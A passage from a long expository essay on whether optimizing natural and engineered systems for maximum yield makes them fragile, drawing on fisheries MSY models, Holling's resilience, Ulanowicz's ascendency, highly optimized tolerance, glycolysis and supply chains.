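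Chunjie Li and colleagues (2023) found that fields of mixed crops produced about 4% less grain on average than the most productive of those crops would have produced alone. But the mixed fields needed less land than separate fields to produce the same amounts of each crop, so they suit a farmer who wants some of each rather than the most grain.

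## Why does holding a natural system at its best yield make it fragile?

Fisheries scientists have to estimate the number of fish from catches and surveys, whereas foresters can count trees directly. Since the 1950s, fisheries scientists have used such estimates to calculate the largest catch that a population can supply every year. Aiming for that catch can make a fish stock fragile even without the uniform planting and worn-out soil that complicate the forest example.

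### The largest sustainable catch

The calculation starts from *logistic growth*. A stock of N tonnes grows each year by

rN(1 − N/K)

tonnes, where r is its growth rate when the fish have plenty of food and space, and K is the *carrying capacity*, the largest stock the waters can support. A small stock adds little because it has few fish to breed, and a stock near K adds little because the fish compete for food. Growth peaks where the slope of the curve, r − 2rN/K, is zero. That happens at half the carrying capacity, N = K/2, where the stock grows by rK/4 a year. This is the *maximum sustainable yield*, or MSY.

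The idea was used for political ends before this equation supported it. According to *MSY needs no epitaph* (Pauly and Froese, 2020), a US State Department magazine printed a bell-shaped MSY curve in 1949 with no theory to justify the shape. The curve implied that Latin American tuna needed more fishing, which suited American boats, and that Alaskan salmon couldn't take any more, which kept out the Japanese. Milner Schaefer derived a proper version from logistic growth in 1954. Most regional fisheries bodies have since adopted MSY, according to Tsikliras and Froese (2019).

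Suppose r is 0.5 and K is 1,000,000 tonnes. The stock then grows fastest, by 125,000 tonnes a year, when it is at 500,000 tonnes. If boats take exactly 125,000 tonnes every year, the stock stays at that level. But if a bad winter cuts it to 450,000 tonnes, it grows by 0.5 × 450,000 × 0.55 = 123,750 tonnes, which is 1,250 less than the boats take. The next year's stock is smaller and grows less, so the shortfall widens.

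The decline is slow at first. If growth and fishing are continuous, the stock takes 20 years to fall from 450,000 tonnes to 400,000, and only 16 more to reach zero. The last 300,000 tonnes disappear in six years. Anyone watching only the catch would see a steady 125,000 tonnes a year almost to the end.

With a smaller fixed catch C, the stock can balance at two levels:

N = (K/2)(1 ± √(1 − C/M))

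where M is the maximum sustainable yield. A catch of 100,000 tonnes gives about 724,000 and 276,000. The stock settles at the higher level, and recovers from any fall that leaves it above the lower one. The difference, about 447,000 tonnes, is a reserve against bad years. Even a 5% cut from the maximum catch leaves a reserve of about 224,000 tonnes. The growth curve is nearly flat at the top, so the last few tonnes of catch use up a lot of safety.

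This is much the clearest case so far of what Bateson feared. But the trouble depends on how managers set the catch as well as on how large they want it to be:

| Yearly catch | Taken from a stock of 450,000 tonnes | Growth of that stock | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 125,000 tonnes | 125,000 | 123,750 | Falls to zero |
| Fixed at 100,000 tonnes | 100,000 | 123,750 | Rises to about 724,000 |
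| 25% of the stock | 112,500 | 123,750 | Rises to 500,000 |

The 25% rule also yields 125,000 tonnes a year once the stock has recovered. In this model, the stock can survive a constant catch if it is small enough, or the maximum catch if it is reduced in bad years, but a constant catch at the maximum leaves no margin.

The weakness of the 25% rule is that managers have to know the size of the stock and its growth rate. If r is really 0.3, taking 25% leaves a stock of only about 167,000 tonnes and a catch of about 42,000. Canada closed its northern cod fishery off Newfoundland in 1992 after a similar measurement error. Its managers had aimed for a fishing rate below the one that gives the maximum yield, but they overestimated the stock, so boats took a far larger share than planned.

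### Lake trout and the lamprey

Real stocks can also fail to recover when fishing stops, which the logistic equation doesn't allow. In *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* (1973), the Canadian ecologist C. S. Holling collected cases from the Great Lakes. Boats on Lake Michigan took around six million pounds of lake trout a year from 1898 to 1940. Catches then rose for four years before they collapsed, and by the 1950s the trout had stopped reproducing and were nearly extinct.

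The immediate trigger was probably the sea lamprey, a parasitic fish that spread through the lakes after engineers built the Welland Canal. Lampreys were still scarce when the trout collapsed. The biologist Stanford Smith argued that even the few deaths they caused were too many for a stock that fishermen were probably already harvesting at its maximum sustained yield. Holling adds that fishing had reduced the trout's ability to withstand any such surprise, and that if the lamprey hadn't caused the collapse, something else would have. His argument goes further than the evidence, since he had no unfished lake with lampreys for comparison.

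Holling used such cases to separate two properties that ecologists had tended to treat as one. *Stability* is how quickly a system returns to equilibrium after a disturbance and how little it fluctuates. *Resilience* is how much disturbance it can absorb and still keep the same basic relationships among its parts. A system returns to its usual pattern only from within a range of conditions called its *domain of attraction*. If a disturbance pushes it outside that range, it settles into a different pattern and may stay there.

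Heavy fishing seems to have pushed the herring of Lake Erie into a lasting decline. They crashed in the early 1920s, before the water had badly deteriorated, and didn't come back when fishing eased. In Windermere, in England, researchers began trapping perch in 1939 to help other fish. The trapping ended in 1947, but long afterward the perch in one basin had still not recovered. Holling suggests that a small population might stay small because its members may have trouble finding mates, and because predators that eat a roughly fixed number of fish take a larger share of a small population than of a big one.

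These are examples of the irreversible change Bateson predicted and Ashby had to assume. Holling admits that his sample is biased, because few cases have long records and some badly disturbed systems have recovered fully.

### From target to limit

In 1977 the Canadian fisheries biologist Peter Larkin published a mock epitaph for maximum sustainable yield (MSY). He argued that heavy fishing removes the older fish, so a stock comes to depend on a few young age groups, and one or two poor spawning years can ruin it. Fishing a mixture of populations for the largest total catch also eliminates the less productive ones. Because species eat one another and compete, no manager can take the maximum catch of every species at once.

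Pauly and Froese accept the point about species but think Larkin dismissed maximum sustainable yield (MSY) too soon. They had once thought the concept too simple, but changed their minds after fitting Schaefer's model to hundreds of stocks. They argue that managers misused it. Several national agencies aimed to keep stocks at 30 to 40% of carrying capacity, although yield peaks at 50% in Schaefer's model. For the orange roughy, a deep-sea fish, managers calculated a single MSY for populations on separate undersea mountains. Many spawning groups collapsed, and fish on one mountain couldn't replace those lost on another.

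Pauly and Froese propose treating maximum sustainable yield (MSY) as a limit. If managers aimed at the stock level that gives MSY and hit it on average, the stock would be below that level half the time. They recommend rebuilding important stocks to about 60% of carrying capacity, which on the logistic curve gives up only 4% of the maximum catch. Both the UN's 1995 agreement on fish stocks and the European Union's fisheries policy now treat MSY as a limit in principle. Melnychuk, Banobi and Hilborn (2013) observed in *Effects of Management Tactics on Meeting Conservation Objectives* that some regions had begun to fish below it.

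Many stocks have recovered since the 1990s. *Effective fisheries management instrumental in improving fish stock status* (Hilborn and colleagues, 2020) covers the stocks that scientists formally assess, which supply about half the world's reported marine catch. On average, these stocks were growing and had reached their targets. Regions with less developed management fished three times as hard and had half the abundance of the assessed stocks. *Fish populations around the world are improving* (Sustainable Fisheries UW, 2020) reports that 78% of the stocks classed as overfished in a 2009 study had since improved. The website that published it also carries Hilborn's newsletter.

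In *Recovery of assessed global fish stocks remains uncertain*, Britten, Duarte and Worm (2021) averaged data on assessed stocks in ten plausible ways and found a recovery in six. But up to 48% of individual stocks were still below their target size, and boats were fishing up to 40% of stocks at more than the sustainable rate. Assessed stocks also tend to belong to countries that can afford enforcement, so it is hard to separate the benefit of assessment from the benefit of wealth.

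The newest global figures from the UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) are worse. The FAO classes 37.6% of 2,665 stocks as overfished, according to Mongabay's *Aquatic animal and terrestrial meat trades now almost on par* (2026). The sustainable share fell about two percentage points in two years, partly because of a change in method (Wyke, *Five takeaways from the FAO's SOFIA Report 2026*, 2026). The gap between fisheries is more informative. Over 91% of assessed tuna stocks are sustainable, compared with 58 of 127 stocks (46%) in the Mediterranean and Black Sea. The FAO's fisheries director, Manuel Barange, told Mongabay that the biggest problem is insufficient management.

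Tuna are valuable, and people still catch them for profit. So fishing for a high yield can avoid collapse if managers measure the stock, leave a safety margin and cut the catch when the stock falls.

### The spruce budworm

Holling was just as worried about managers who try to stop a system from fluctuating. His best-known example is the spruce budworm, a moth of eastern North America whose caterpillars eat the needles of balsam fir and spruce. The budworm is extremely rare for decades at a time, then multiplies and kills mature fir over huge areas. The outbreaks do less damage to the spruce and birch, which the fir would otherwise crowd out. The outbreaks make the forest very unstable, but Holling considered it very resilient because they preserve its mixture of trees.

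Ludwig, Jones and Holling (1978), in *Qualitative Analysis of Insect Outbreak Systems*, modelled the budworm population B with an equation that starts out like the one for fish:

dB/dt = rB(1 − B/K) − βB²/(α² + B²)

The last term is the number of budworm caterpillars that birds eat. It rises with the caterpillar population but levels off at β, since birds can eat only so much. In a young forest, the birds keep the caterpillars rare. As the trees grow, K rises because there is more food, and α rises because the caterpillars are spread over more foliage and harder to find. Eventually the birds can't keep up, and the population jumps to outbreak numbers. It falls back only after the trees lose far more foliage than they gained just before the jump.

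New Brunswick began spraying its forests with insecticide in 1952. This saved wood for the pulp mills, but it also preserved large areas of mature fir, the food that sustains an insect outbreak. The province therefore had to keep spraying or risk a larger outbreak.

The biologist Tomo Royama disputed this explanation of outbreaks in 1984. He argued that budworm numbers rise and fall in a cycle of about 35 years, without jumping between a low and a high equilibrium, and that the cycle is driven mainly by caterpillar deaths from parasites, probably disease, and other causes. If he is right, the threshold in the model doesn't explain the outbreaks, though spraying could still leave more old fir for the next outbreak.

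Holling and Meffe (1996), in *Command and Control and the Pathology of Natural Resource Management*, developed a general theory from cases like this. An agency sets a target, such as fewer pests, fires or floods, and meets it for years. The system loses its natural variation and becomes less resilient, while the agency grows more efficient at its narrow job and stops looking for problems. People build houses on the flood plain or mills beside the forest, which makes the control harder to stop. Holling and Meffe propose a "Golden Rule" that managers should try to keep "critical types and ranges of natural variation".

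The rule doesn't specify which types are critical, which a manager must know to follow it. Cox (2016), in *The Pathology of Command and Control*, complains that even the founding works state the theory inconsistently and informally, which makes it hard to test. The budworm case also mixes two possible causes. Spraying suppressed a fluctuation, but it also kept more old fir standing, which might have been dangerous however the managers had preserved it.

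### Smoothing out the bad years

A simulation can separate these causes. In *Allowing variance may enlarge the safe operating space for exploited ecosystems*, Carpenter, Brock and colleagues (2015) took three established models, of a lake, a fishery and a cattle range, and gave each a manager who tries to reduce variation over the next few years.

Their lake is based on Lake Mendota in Wisconsin, which gets phosphorus from farms and towns. In the model without random shocks, the water stays clear if less than 1.47 grams of phosphorus per square metre enters each year. Above 1.84 grams it turns murky and fills with algae, and between those two levels it goes through cycles. The manager runs a sewage plant and adjusts its discharge to offset recent shocks. Phosphorus in the water then varies less over periods shorter than about six years, but more over longer ones. The lake also leaves its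 clear state at a lower average input than it would without a manager.

Slow variation is more dangerous because bad years then come in runs. A lake may withstand a bad year if a good one follows, but several in a row can push it over the threshold.

A similar effect occurs in linear control systems, where reducing variance at some frequencies raises it at others because the average of the logarithm of variance stays fixed. If a controller halves the variance over half the frequencies, it has to double it, on average, over the rest. If each half starts with a variance of 1, the total rises from 2 to at least 2.5. So a controller that makes the next few years calmer can make the system more variable overall. Carpenter and colleagues note that no theory this complete exists for nonlinear systems such as lakes.

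The fishery model has two versions. In the first, an imaginary manager smooths short-term environmental shocks without changing the fishing pressure. The population collapses at a lower fishing rate than it would without the manager, which is the clearest evidence that suppressing short-term variation can do harm by itself. In the second, the manager smooths the catch. The population again collapses at a lower fishing rate, but the average catch also rises slightly, so some of the harm comes from heavier fishing.

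Heavy fishing brings the stock closer to its threshold, while keeping the catch steady makes shocks last longer. The fixed catch of 125,000 tonnes did some of both, because it kept the stock near the threshold and did not fall in bad years, so the stock took the full loss.

When managers of the cattle range controlled shrubs and trees to smooth the supply of grass, the grass gave way to woodland at a lower density of cattle. When they instead accepted more variation from year to year in exchange for less variation over the long run, the grass stayed abundant at every density the researchers tried.

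These results depend on a manager whose reactions to recent years shift the variation to longer periods. A town that diverts all its sewage from a lake reduces both the average input and its fluctuations, and nothing in the model suggests that this harms the lake. Carpenter and colleagues also list harms they didn't simulate. Managers who suppress fluctuations learn less about the system and may miss a warning, since many systems fluctuate more as they approach a threshold. Organisms that are never exposed to mild stress may also become less hardy, which fits the finding that tidepool sculpins tolerated salt better after a spell of warmth.

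Experiments on living populations are scarcer. *Harvested populations are more variable only in more variable environments* reports a laboratory experiment on small invertebrates, in which harvesting that thinned out certain ages or stages made the populations less stable. However, their numbers fluctuated significantly more only when the environment also varied. A harvested stock may therefore look safe while conditions stay steady.

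### Hundreds of salmon populations

Some natural variation steadies a harvest. The sockeye salmon that return from the ocean to breed in Bristol Bay, Alaska, belong to several hundred populations, each adapted to its own stream or lake shore. Some populations do well in conditions that hold others back, which keeps the fishery as a whole stable, according to Scientific American. In 2010, Daniel Schindler and colleagues used five decades of records to estimate that the total return would vary 2.2 times as much from year to year if all the fish belonged to one population, and that managers would have to close the fishery ten times as often.

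This is the *portfolio effect*, named after the way investors spread their money. If n populations of equal size vary equally and have an average correlation of ρ, the total varies, relative to its size, by

√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

times as much as one population does. A hundred populations with a correlation of 0.2 give 0.46, or about 2.2 times less variation, the same as the estimate for Bristol Bay. If the correlation rises to 0.6, the total varies only 1.3 times less than a single population, and adding more populations hardly helps. Nor does diversity protect against something that hits every population at once, such as a warm ocean.

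Alaska manages Bristol Bay for a high yield too. Its managers set a range for the number of fish that should reach each main river to spawn, and open or close fishing to meet it. The catch rises and falls with the run, and each main river keeps its own spawners, so a high yield can coexist with a lot of variation.

But a yield target can also destroy this kind of diversity, as Larkin warned. Take two populations that boats can't tell apart, each with a carrying capacity of 1,000,000 tonnes. One has a growth rate of 1.0 and the other 0.3. If boats take 23% of both every year, both survive and the total catch is about 231,000 tonnes. If they take 50%, the slower population dies out, but the faster one alone supplies 250,000 tonnes. Maximizing the sustainable yield therefore wipes out one population to increase the catch by about 8%. A manager who looked only at the average catch would have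 no reason to object, because the equation leaves out bad years, when the lost population might have helped.

Moore, McClure and colleagues (2010), in *Synchronization and portfolio performance of threatened salmon*, compared Bristol Bay with the Snake River basin in the north-western United States, where people have altered the rivers much more. Over 40 years, more than 90% of the Snake River's Chinook salmon populations became more synchronized with one another, while the Alaskan sockeye showed no such trend. Over the same period, hatcheries released increasing numbers of fish into the Snake River basin. Hatchery fish may make populations more alike by breeding with wild fish, but dams can also expose them to the same conditions, and the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

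## Can the balance between efficiency and reserve be measured?

An equation for the average catch leaves out the help that a spare fish population might give in bad years. Protecting such reserves requires a way to measure them, which Bateson never proposed. The American ecologist Robert Ulanowicz did, for food webs and other networks. He maps the flows through a web, such as the carbon that passes from plants to grazers to predators. He then splits the pattern of flows into an orderly part, which he treats as efficiency, and a leftover part, which he treats as reserve. *Quantifying sustainability* (Ulanowicz, Goerner and colleagues, 2009) starts from Bateson's observation that science deals mostly with things that are present, and tries to measure something absent, the order that a system lacks.

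### Splitting up the flow

Let p be the share of the total flow that takes a particular route. The *entropy* of the flows, in bits, is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

H is high when the flow spreads evenly over many routes. The *mutual information* is

I = Σ p log₂ [p / (p_out × p_in)]

where p_out is the share of all flow that leaves the route's source, and p_in is the share that reaches its destination. I is high when knowing where a unit came from helps to predict where it will go. The ratio a = I/H runs from 0, where the source gives no clue to the destination, to 1, where it settles the matter.

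Suppose two sources, A and B, send 100 units to two users, X and Y:

| A to X | A to Y | B to X | B to Y | H (bits) | I (bits) | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 1.72 | 0.28 | 0.16 |

In the last network, each source sends half the flow and each user receives half, so every route would carry 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of the total if source and user were unrelated. Instead, the two main routes carry 0.4 each and the two side routes carry 0.1 each. I is 0.8 × log₂(0.4/0.25) + 0.2 × log₂(0.1/0.25), or 0.54 − 0.26 = 0.28.

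Multiplying I by the total flow gives what Ulanowicz calls *ascendency*, and multiplying H − I by the total flow gives the *reserve*. The last network has an ascendency of 28 and a reserve of 144.

Ulanowicz and his colleagues illustrate this with hypothetical changes to the food web of the cypress swamps in southern Florida, where carbon passes from prawns to alligators through turtles, large fish and snakes. The fish are the most efficient route. If they displaced the turtles and snakes, the total flow would rise from 102.6 to 121.8 milligrams of carbon per square metre a year, but the reserve would fall from 121 to zero. A virus that struck the fish would then cut the alligators' supply in proportion. If the turtles and snakes were still there when the fish died, they might take over much of the flow, and the total would drop only to 99.7. The reserve is meant to measure this capacity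 to make up for a lost route.

However, Ulanowicz's reserve measures the variety of routes in use, not spare capacity. An idle route carries no flow, so it adds nothing to H. The network with two flows of 50 has no reserve by this measure even if each source also has an empty pipe to the other user, while the network with four flows of 25 has the most reserve possible even if all its pipes are full. Bateson's telephone exchange is most flexible when every line is idle, but then it has no flows to measure. The variety of routes may be a fair guide to spare capacity in a food web, since a predator that already eats three kinds of prey can probably eat more of one of them, but it may be a poor guide in a factory or a water system.

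### Where the peak comes from

Ulanowicz scores the balance with the formula −a ln a. The score is zero when a is 0 or 1, and it peaks at a = 1/e, or about 0.37, where the slope, −(ln a + 1), is zero. In the network with two sources and two users, flows of 45, 5, 5 and 45 come very close to the peak. Under this formula, the best balance therefore puts about a tenth of the flow on the side routes, but the calculation doesn't include how often the main routes fail or what the side routes cost to run.

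The reasons for choosing this formula were mathematical. An earlier proposal had been to multiply ascendency by reserve, which puts the best balance at one half. Ulanowicz and colleagues preferred −a ln a because it has the same form as the rest of information theory, and they say openly that there is no more reason to expect the best balance at 1/e than at one half. They therefore added an adjustable number, b:

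F = −e a^b ln(a^b)

The curve peaks at a = e^(−1/b), so the right value of b could put the peak anywhere. The researchers hoped to estimate b from real ecosystems but had too little data.

Instead they used a plot of real food webs. One axis showed the effective number of links per species or group, and the other the effective number of steps that material takes through the web. The real webs all fell inside a rectangle, from 1 to about 3 links and from 2 to 4.5 steps, which the researchers call the *window of vitality*. They assumed that webs far from every edge are the safest and took the centre as the optimum. This gives a = 0.46 and b = 1.288. (They print the centre as 1.25 links, but their value of a requires 2, which is where the middle actually lies.)

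The number 1.288 therefore comes from an assumption about rectangles, not from data on ecosystem survival. They also acknowledge that one edge of the rectangle is arbitrary. If they had drawn it at 5.5 steps instead of 4.5, the optimum would have been about 0.49. The window is also wide in terms of a, since a web inside it could have any value from 0.24 to 1.

Wei and Zhou (2026) blur this history in *On the existence of Ulanowicz's optimal structural resilience in complex networks*, where they write that Ulanowicz defined his formula after observing that ecosystems often lie close to 1/e. Some evidence supports the observation. Energy flows in Cone Spring, a much-studied small ecosystem, give a = 0.418. Most of the webs above 0.46 were early maps with only a few compartments, and more detailed maps tend to give lower values. But the ecologist Robert Christian found that randomly assembled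 webs also approached 1/e if they were stable. This suggests that the ratio is connected to stability, but it also means that webs can end up near 1/e without being tuned by natural selection.

The Florida example shows how poorly the score can track what it is supposed to measure. With all three predators, a is 0.31. It rises to 0.39 after the fish die, and both versions of the formula then give the swamp a better score. Ulanowicz and his colleagues define *robustness* as F multiplied by the total flow, and with b = 1.288 it rises from about 93 to 98 after the fish die. Even if the swamp had more variety than it needed, as they could argue, it has lost its best route and nearly half its reserve, and it would be less able to cope if the turtles died next.

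### What counts as one compartment?

An ecologist has to decide which species to group together before mapping a food web. If the ecologist counted the turtles, fish and snakes as "middle predators", the swamp would become a single chain from prawns to middle predators to alligators, with a = 1 and no reserve, even though no animal had changed its diet. A manager using this coarser map would try to add variety that the swamp already had.

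Real maps differ less than this. *The effects of aggregation on the performance of the inverse method* examines how grouping and the estimation of unmeasured flows affect such indices. For some, grouping mattered as much as errors in the estimated flows. The paper urges "extreme care" in comparing food webs built by different methods, but recommends relative ascendency, the ratio a, as one of the most useful indices for doing so. Clustering near 0.37 may therefore persist under modest changes in grouping, but not in the coarsest maps, as the early webs with high values of a show.

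A single score may also hide changes that go in opposite directions. *Robustness and Directed Structures in Ecological Flow Networks* (2013) compares ten ecological flow networks with reference networks. The real structures made the networks more robust in one respect, probably because many predators have several prey and many prey have several predators. But they weakened the part of the network in which material can travel from any point to any other.

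### Trade, money and power grids

Researchers have since calculated the ratio for many systems besides food webs. Kharrazi, Rovenskaya and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying the sustainability of economic resource networks*, applied it to trade. Other groups used it to follow phosphorus through China's farms and diets from 1600 to 2012, and to argue in 2024 that the country's nitrogen and phosphorus network had become dangerously less resilient. Such studies can show that a pattern of flows has changed. Calling the change a loss of resilience assumes that the formula's peak is in the right place, and the 2009 paper warned that economies might well have a different optimum from ecosystems.

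The claims about money go furthest. In *Is Our Monetary Structure a Systemic Cause for Financial Instability?*, Lietaer, Ulanowicz and colleagues (2010) argue that a "monoculture" of national currencies makes the financial system unstable. Bernard Lietaer had already recommended complementary currencies in a 2001 book, and in the 2009 paper he and his co-authors endorse them based on a model of food webs. They don't measure any economy, but suggest that economists use old data on cash flows to find where an economy's window lies. Currencies may well be too uniform, but showing this would require evidence about banks and payments.

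Power grids would allow a better test, because engineers can simulate breakdowns. They could redesign a grid to bring its flows closer to the balance in food webs, then disable components and measure how well the grid still works. If the redesigned grid did better, the reason might only be its extra connections, which would help most grids even if they were designed using a different measure. To support a peak at 0.37, engineers would have to show that a grid at that value does better than equally expensive grids at 0.25 and 0.5.

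Wei and Zhou proved in January 2026 that any network with at least three nodes can reach a = 1/e if its designer is free to choose the flows. A one-way ring has a = 1, and a network with equal flows between all pairs has a below 1/e. If the designer gradually blends one into the other, a must pass through 1/e. The proof doesn't show that this value is worth reaching. Wei and Zhou point out that the measure leaves out shocks, costs and capacity limits, and they don't offer their result as an engineering tool.

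### Firebreaks in the right places

Ulanowicz's ratio describes a pattern of flows but doesn't explain why an efficient system should break. The control theorist John Doyle worked on two models that offer an explanation. In the simpler one, from Carlson and Doyle's *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, a forester plants trees on a grid of 32 by 32 sites. A spark then lands somewhere, and if it hits a tree, the fire burns every tree connected to it. The yield is the average share of the grid that still has trees afterwards.

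If the forester plants at random, the yield rises with the number of trees until they cover roughly 59% of the sites. Around that density most of the trees form one connected cluster, and further planting mainly adds trees that will burn. A forester who knows where sparks usually land can do much better by leaving lines of empty sites as firebreaks. Planting trees one at a time, each where it raises the expected yield most, gives a yield above 0.9.

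The best design has more firebreaks where sparks are more common. In a continuous version of the model, the best area for a patch is proportional to the spark probability raised to the power −2/3, so where sparks are eight times rarer, the patches are four times as large. Most fires stay small, but a spark in an unlikely place can burn an enormous patch. If sparks start landing evenly across the forest, the large patches burn far more often. One tree planted by mistake in a firebreak also lets fire through. Random planting isn't sensitive to such details because it doesn't depend on a designed layout.

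Carlson and Doyle call this combination of robustness to expected trouble and fragility to unexpected trouble *highly optimized tolerance*. It resembles Bateson's argument, since the forester has raised the yield by relying on conditions staying the same. But at the same density, the designed forest's average fire is much smaller than a random forest's. The optimization has reduced the losses the forester knew about and left the forest exposed to losses left out of the calculation. Carlson and Doyle say that engineers commonly deal with this exposure by accepting less than the peak yield.

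How much efficiency is lost by keeping a reserve depends on the system. Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, gave the forester a different goal, in which a large loss counts for more than several small ones that add up to the same area. On a grid of 128 by 128 sites, the average yield fell from 0.904 to 0.900, or to 0.888 with stronger aversion to large losses. But very large fires became much rarer, and a fire that destroyed everything became impossible. Newman and his colleagues expected that the smaller patches would also limit the damage from gaps in firebreaks or misplaced sparks, but they didn't test this. They add that safety could reduce yield more in other models. The model forest also wasn't meant to be realistic, and large fires are much more common relative to small ones in real forests than in the optimized model.

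### Steady energy in a cell

Some trade-offs hold whatever the goal. In *Glycolytic Oscillations and Limits on Robust Efficiency*, Chandra, Buzi and Doyle (2011) derived one for *glycolysis*. This chain of reactions breaks down glucose to make ATP, the molecule that cells use to carry energy. The early steps consume two ATP molecules and the later ones produce four, so a cell that runs low on ATP also runs low on what it needs to make more.

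Cells control this partly by feedback, in which ATP slows an enzyme near the start of the chain. Let h be the strength of that feedback. In a simplified model, when demand for ATP changes by a small fraction, its level eventually shifts by 1/(h − 1) times that fraction. Stronger feedback therefore holds ATP steadier. But the system settles down only if

0 < h − 1 < k + 2g

where k is the speed of the later reactions, which depends on how much enzyme the cell makes, and g is the strength of a second feedback on a later enzyme.

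With k = 3 and no second feedback, a 3% rise in demand makes ATP settle 3% lower when h = 2 and 1.5% lower when h = 3. At h = 4 it should settle only 1% lower, but the inequality fails and the level swings up and down indefinitely. A cell that keeps h at 3 but makes less enzyme, so that k falls to 1, also becomes unstable. It can regain stability by making more enzyme, which uses energy and materials, or by adding the second feedback, which requires a more complicated enzyme. With g = 1 and k = 3, h can be almost 6 without the cell losing stability.

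Chandra and her colleagues prove that a similar bound applies to any linear controller acting on the early enzyme, not just this kind of feedback, because the chain needs its own product to run. Damping some disturbances amplifies others, as in the model lake, where the manager reduced variation over the next few years but increased it over the long run. The constraint is tighter in glycolysis because the amplification has to fit into a limited range of frequencies. Siami, Motee and colleagues (2017), in *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Autocatalytic Pathways*, derive hard limits for nonlinear models as well, and find that the tradeoff for better performance becomes more severe as the chain gets longer.

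Experiments give the model some support. Chandra and her colleagues grew yeast on alcohol, which leaves the cells with less of the later enzymes, then starved them briefly and switched them to glucose without oxygen. Signals from some of the cells fluctuated before settling, as the model predicts when k is low. Signals from yeast grown on glucose didn't fluctuate this way. None of the cells kept oscillating, though, and other researchers have seen lasting oscillations only in cell extracts and dense suspensions. The model is also too simple to predict exact numbers.

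This supports Bateson more strongly than the forest does, because the limit holds whatever the goal is. A cell has to trade off steadier ATP, fewer enzymes and simpler enzymes against one another. The result also shows why a single ratio of efficiency to reserve is unlikely to be enough. The second feedback keeps ATP steadier without more enzyme, but it requires added complexity, which Ulanowicz's ratio doesn't include. The equations don't give a universal best balance, because it depends on how much demand fluctuates and how much of the cell's resources each enzyme uses.

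### Spare capacity in supply chains

One company may pay for a reserve that benefits another. Capponi, Du and Stiglitz (2024), in *Are Supply Networks Efficiently Resilient?*, model companies that make parts for other companies. Each supplier must build capacity before it knows how much its customers will need. It can hire workers later, but they are a poor substitute for machines it didn't buy. If capacity and labour have equal weight in production, for example, doubling output from the same machines takes four times as much labour.

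Suppliers in the model build too little capacity. When one of them adds capacity, its costs fall in busy times, and competition forces it to pass on part of the saving in lower prices. If it builds less, the shortage lets it charge more. The supplier pays the full cost of the reserve but gets only part of the benefit. Customers can protect themselves by ordering in advance, but they can't buy insurance against every shock, and many rely on whatever they can buy at the last minute.

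The shortfall occurs even when suppliers can meet all demand, because they meet it at a higher cost than they would with more capacity. It doesn't depend on disasters or fear of risk. But even an ideal planner in Capponi and colleagues' model would leave some shocks uncovered, because capacity that almost never gets used is wasteful. The best amount of capacity varies with the cost of machines, the number of competing suppliers and how easily customers can switch between suppliers' parts. The researchers suggest subsidizing capacity, ordering more in advance and strengthening competition. Their result is a theorem about a simplified economy, so we can't use it to estimate the shortfall in any actual industry.

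Some economies have more reserve than their companies' plans suggest. Calvó López and Golub point out in *Strategies to secure America's supply chains* that an economy has more ways to substitute than a single company does. Germany bought more than half its gas from Russia before the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. When the deliveries stopped, companies saved gas, switched fuels and bought from other countries, and Germany avoided the collapse that some industrialists had predicted. This is compatible with the model, in which easy substitution narrows the gap between the capacity that suppliers build and the best amount. Norwegian gas can replace Russian gas, but carmakers that ran short of particular chips during the pandemic had no ready substitute and had to leave cars unfinished.

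## Is aiming for an optimum different from maximizing a better objective?

One could read the forest and fishery cases as showing only that people maximized the wrong quantity. The foresters ignored what the soil needed, and the fishery managers ignored bad years. On this view, Bateson's advice to seek optimal rather than maximal values means choosing a better objective and maximizing it.

The argument is short. If something has a best amount, then some amounts are better than others, and anyone can turn that ranking into a score. Suppose an animal does best with 5 units of calcium, and does equally badly with one unit more or one unit less. Then the score

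S(x) = −(x − 5)²

is 0 at 5 units, −1 at 4 or 6, and −25 at 0 or 10. An animal that keeps its calcium at 5 doesn't maximize calcium, but it does maximize S. If it does equally well anywhere from 4 to 6, a score that is flat between those values works too. The method works for any finite list of options that someone can rank consistently, because one can simply number them from worst to best.

Bateson almost made this argument. He wrote that the Balinese seemed to maximize "stability", and that one could rephrase his umpire's job as maximizing the chances *against* the maximization of any single variable. Taken literally, this would make stability a monotone value, which he later said doesn't exist in biology. The contradiction disappears if we separate the ingredients of a good life from the overall score. There can be too much calcium, and perhaps too much stability, but the score can't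 be too high, because a higher score means a better outcome by definition.

The objection is correct but trivial, because any behaviour maximizes a score that assigns 1 to whatever the animal does and 0 to everything else. Such a score is useless for predicting behaviour or recommending it. To show that Bateson's optima come from maximizing, a critic needs an objective that can be stated in advance. For biologists, reproductive success is an obvious candidate.

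### Eggs and seeds

The ornithologist David Lack argued in the 1940s that birds tend to lay the number of eggs that gives them the most surviving young. Suppose each chick in a brood of n survives with probability 1 − n/12, because the parents divide the food. The expected number of survivors is n(1 − n/12), which is 2.25 for three eggs, 3 for six and 2.25 for nine. Six is an optimal value in Bateson's sense, and maximizing the number of survivors gives that value. Biologists call it *stabilizing selection* when individuals near the middle of a range leave the most offspring.

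Maximizing long-run growth can also lead to keeping a reserve, because populations grow by multiplication. If a population triples one year and falls to a tenth of its size the next, it is left at 0.3 times its original size, even though the average of 3 and 0.1 is 1.55. Long-run growth depends on the *geometric mean* of the yearly growth factors, so one very bad year can cancel many good ones. For two equally common kinds of year with growth factors a and b, the geometric mean is √(ab).

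Desert plants that live for a single season face this problem. Suppose half of all years are wet. A seed that sprouts leaves four seeds in a wet year and none in a dry one, while a seed that stays in the ground has a 90% chance of surviving the year. If a share g of the seeds sprouts, their number multiplies by 4g + 0.9(1 − g) in a wet year and by 0.9(1 − g) in a dry one:

| Share that sprouts | Wet year | Dry year | Average | Long-run growth per year |
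|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 50% | 2.45 | 0.45 | 1.45 | 1.05 |
| 35% | 1.99 | 0.59 | 1.29 | 1.08 |
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

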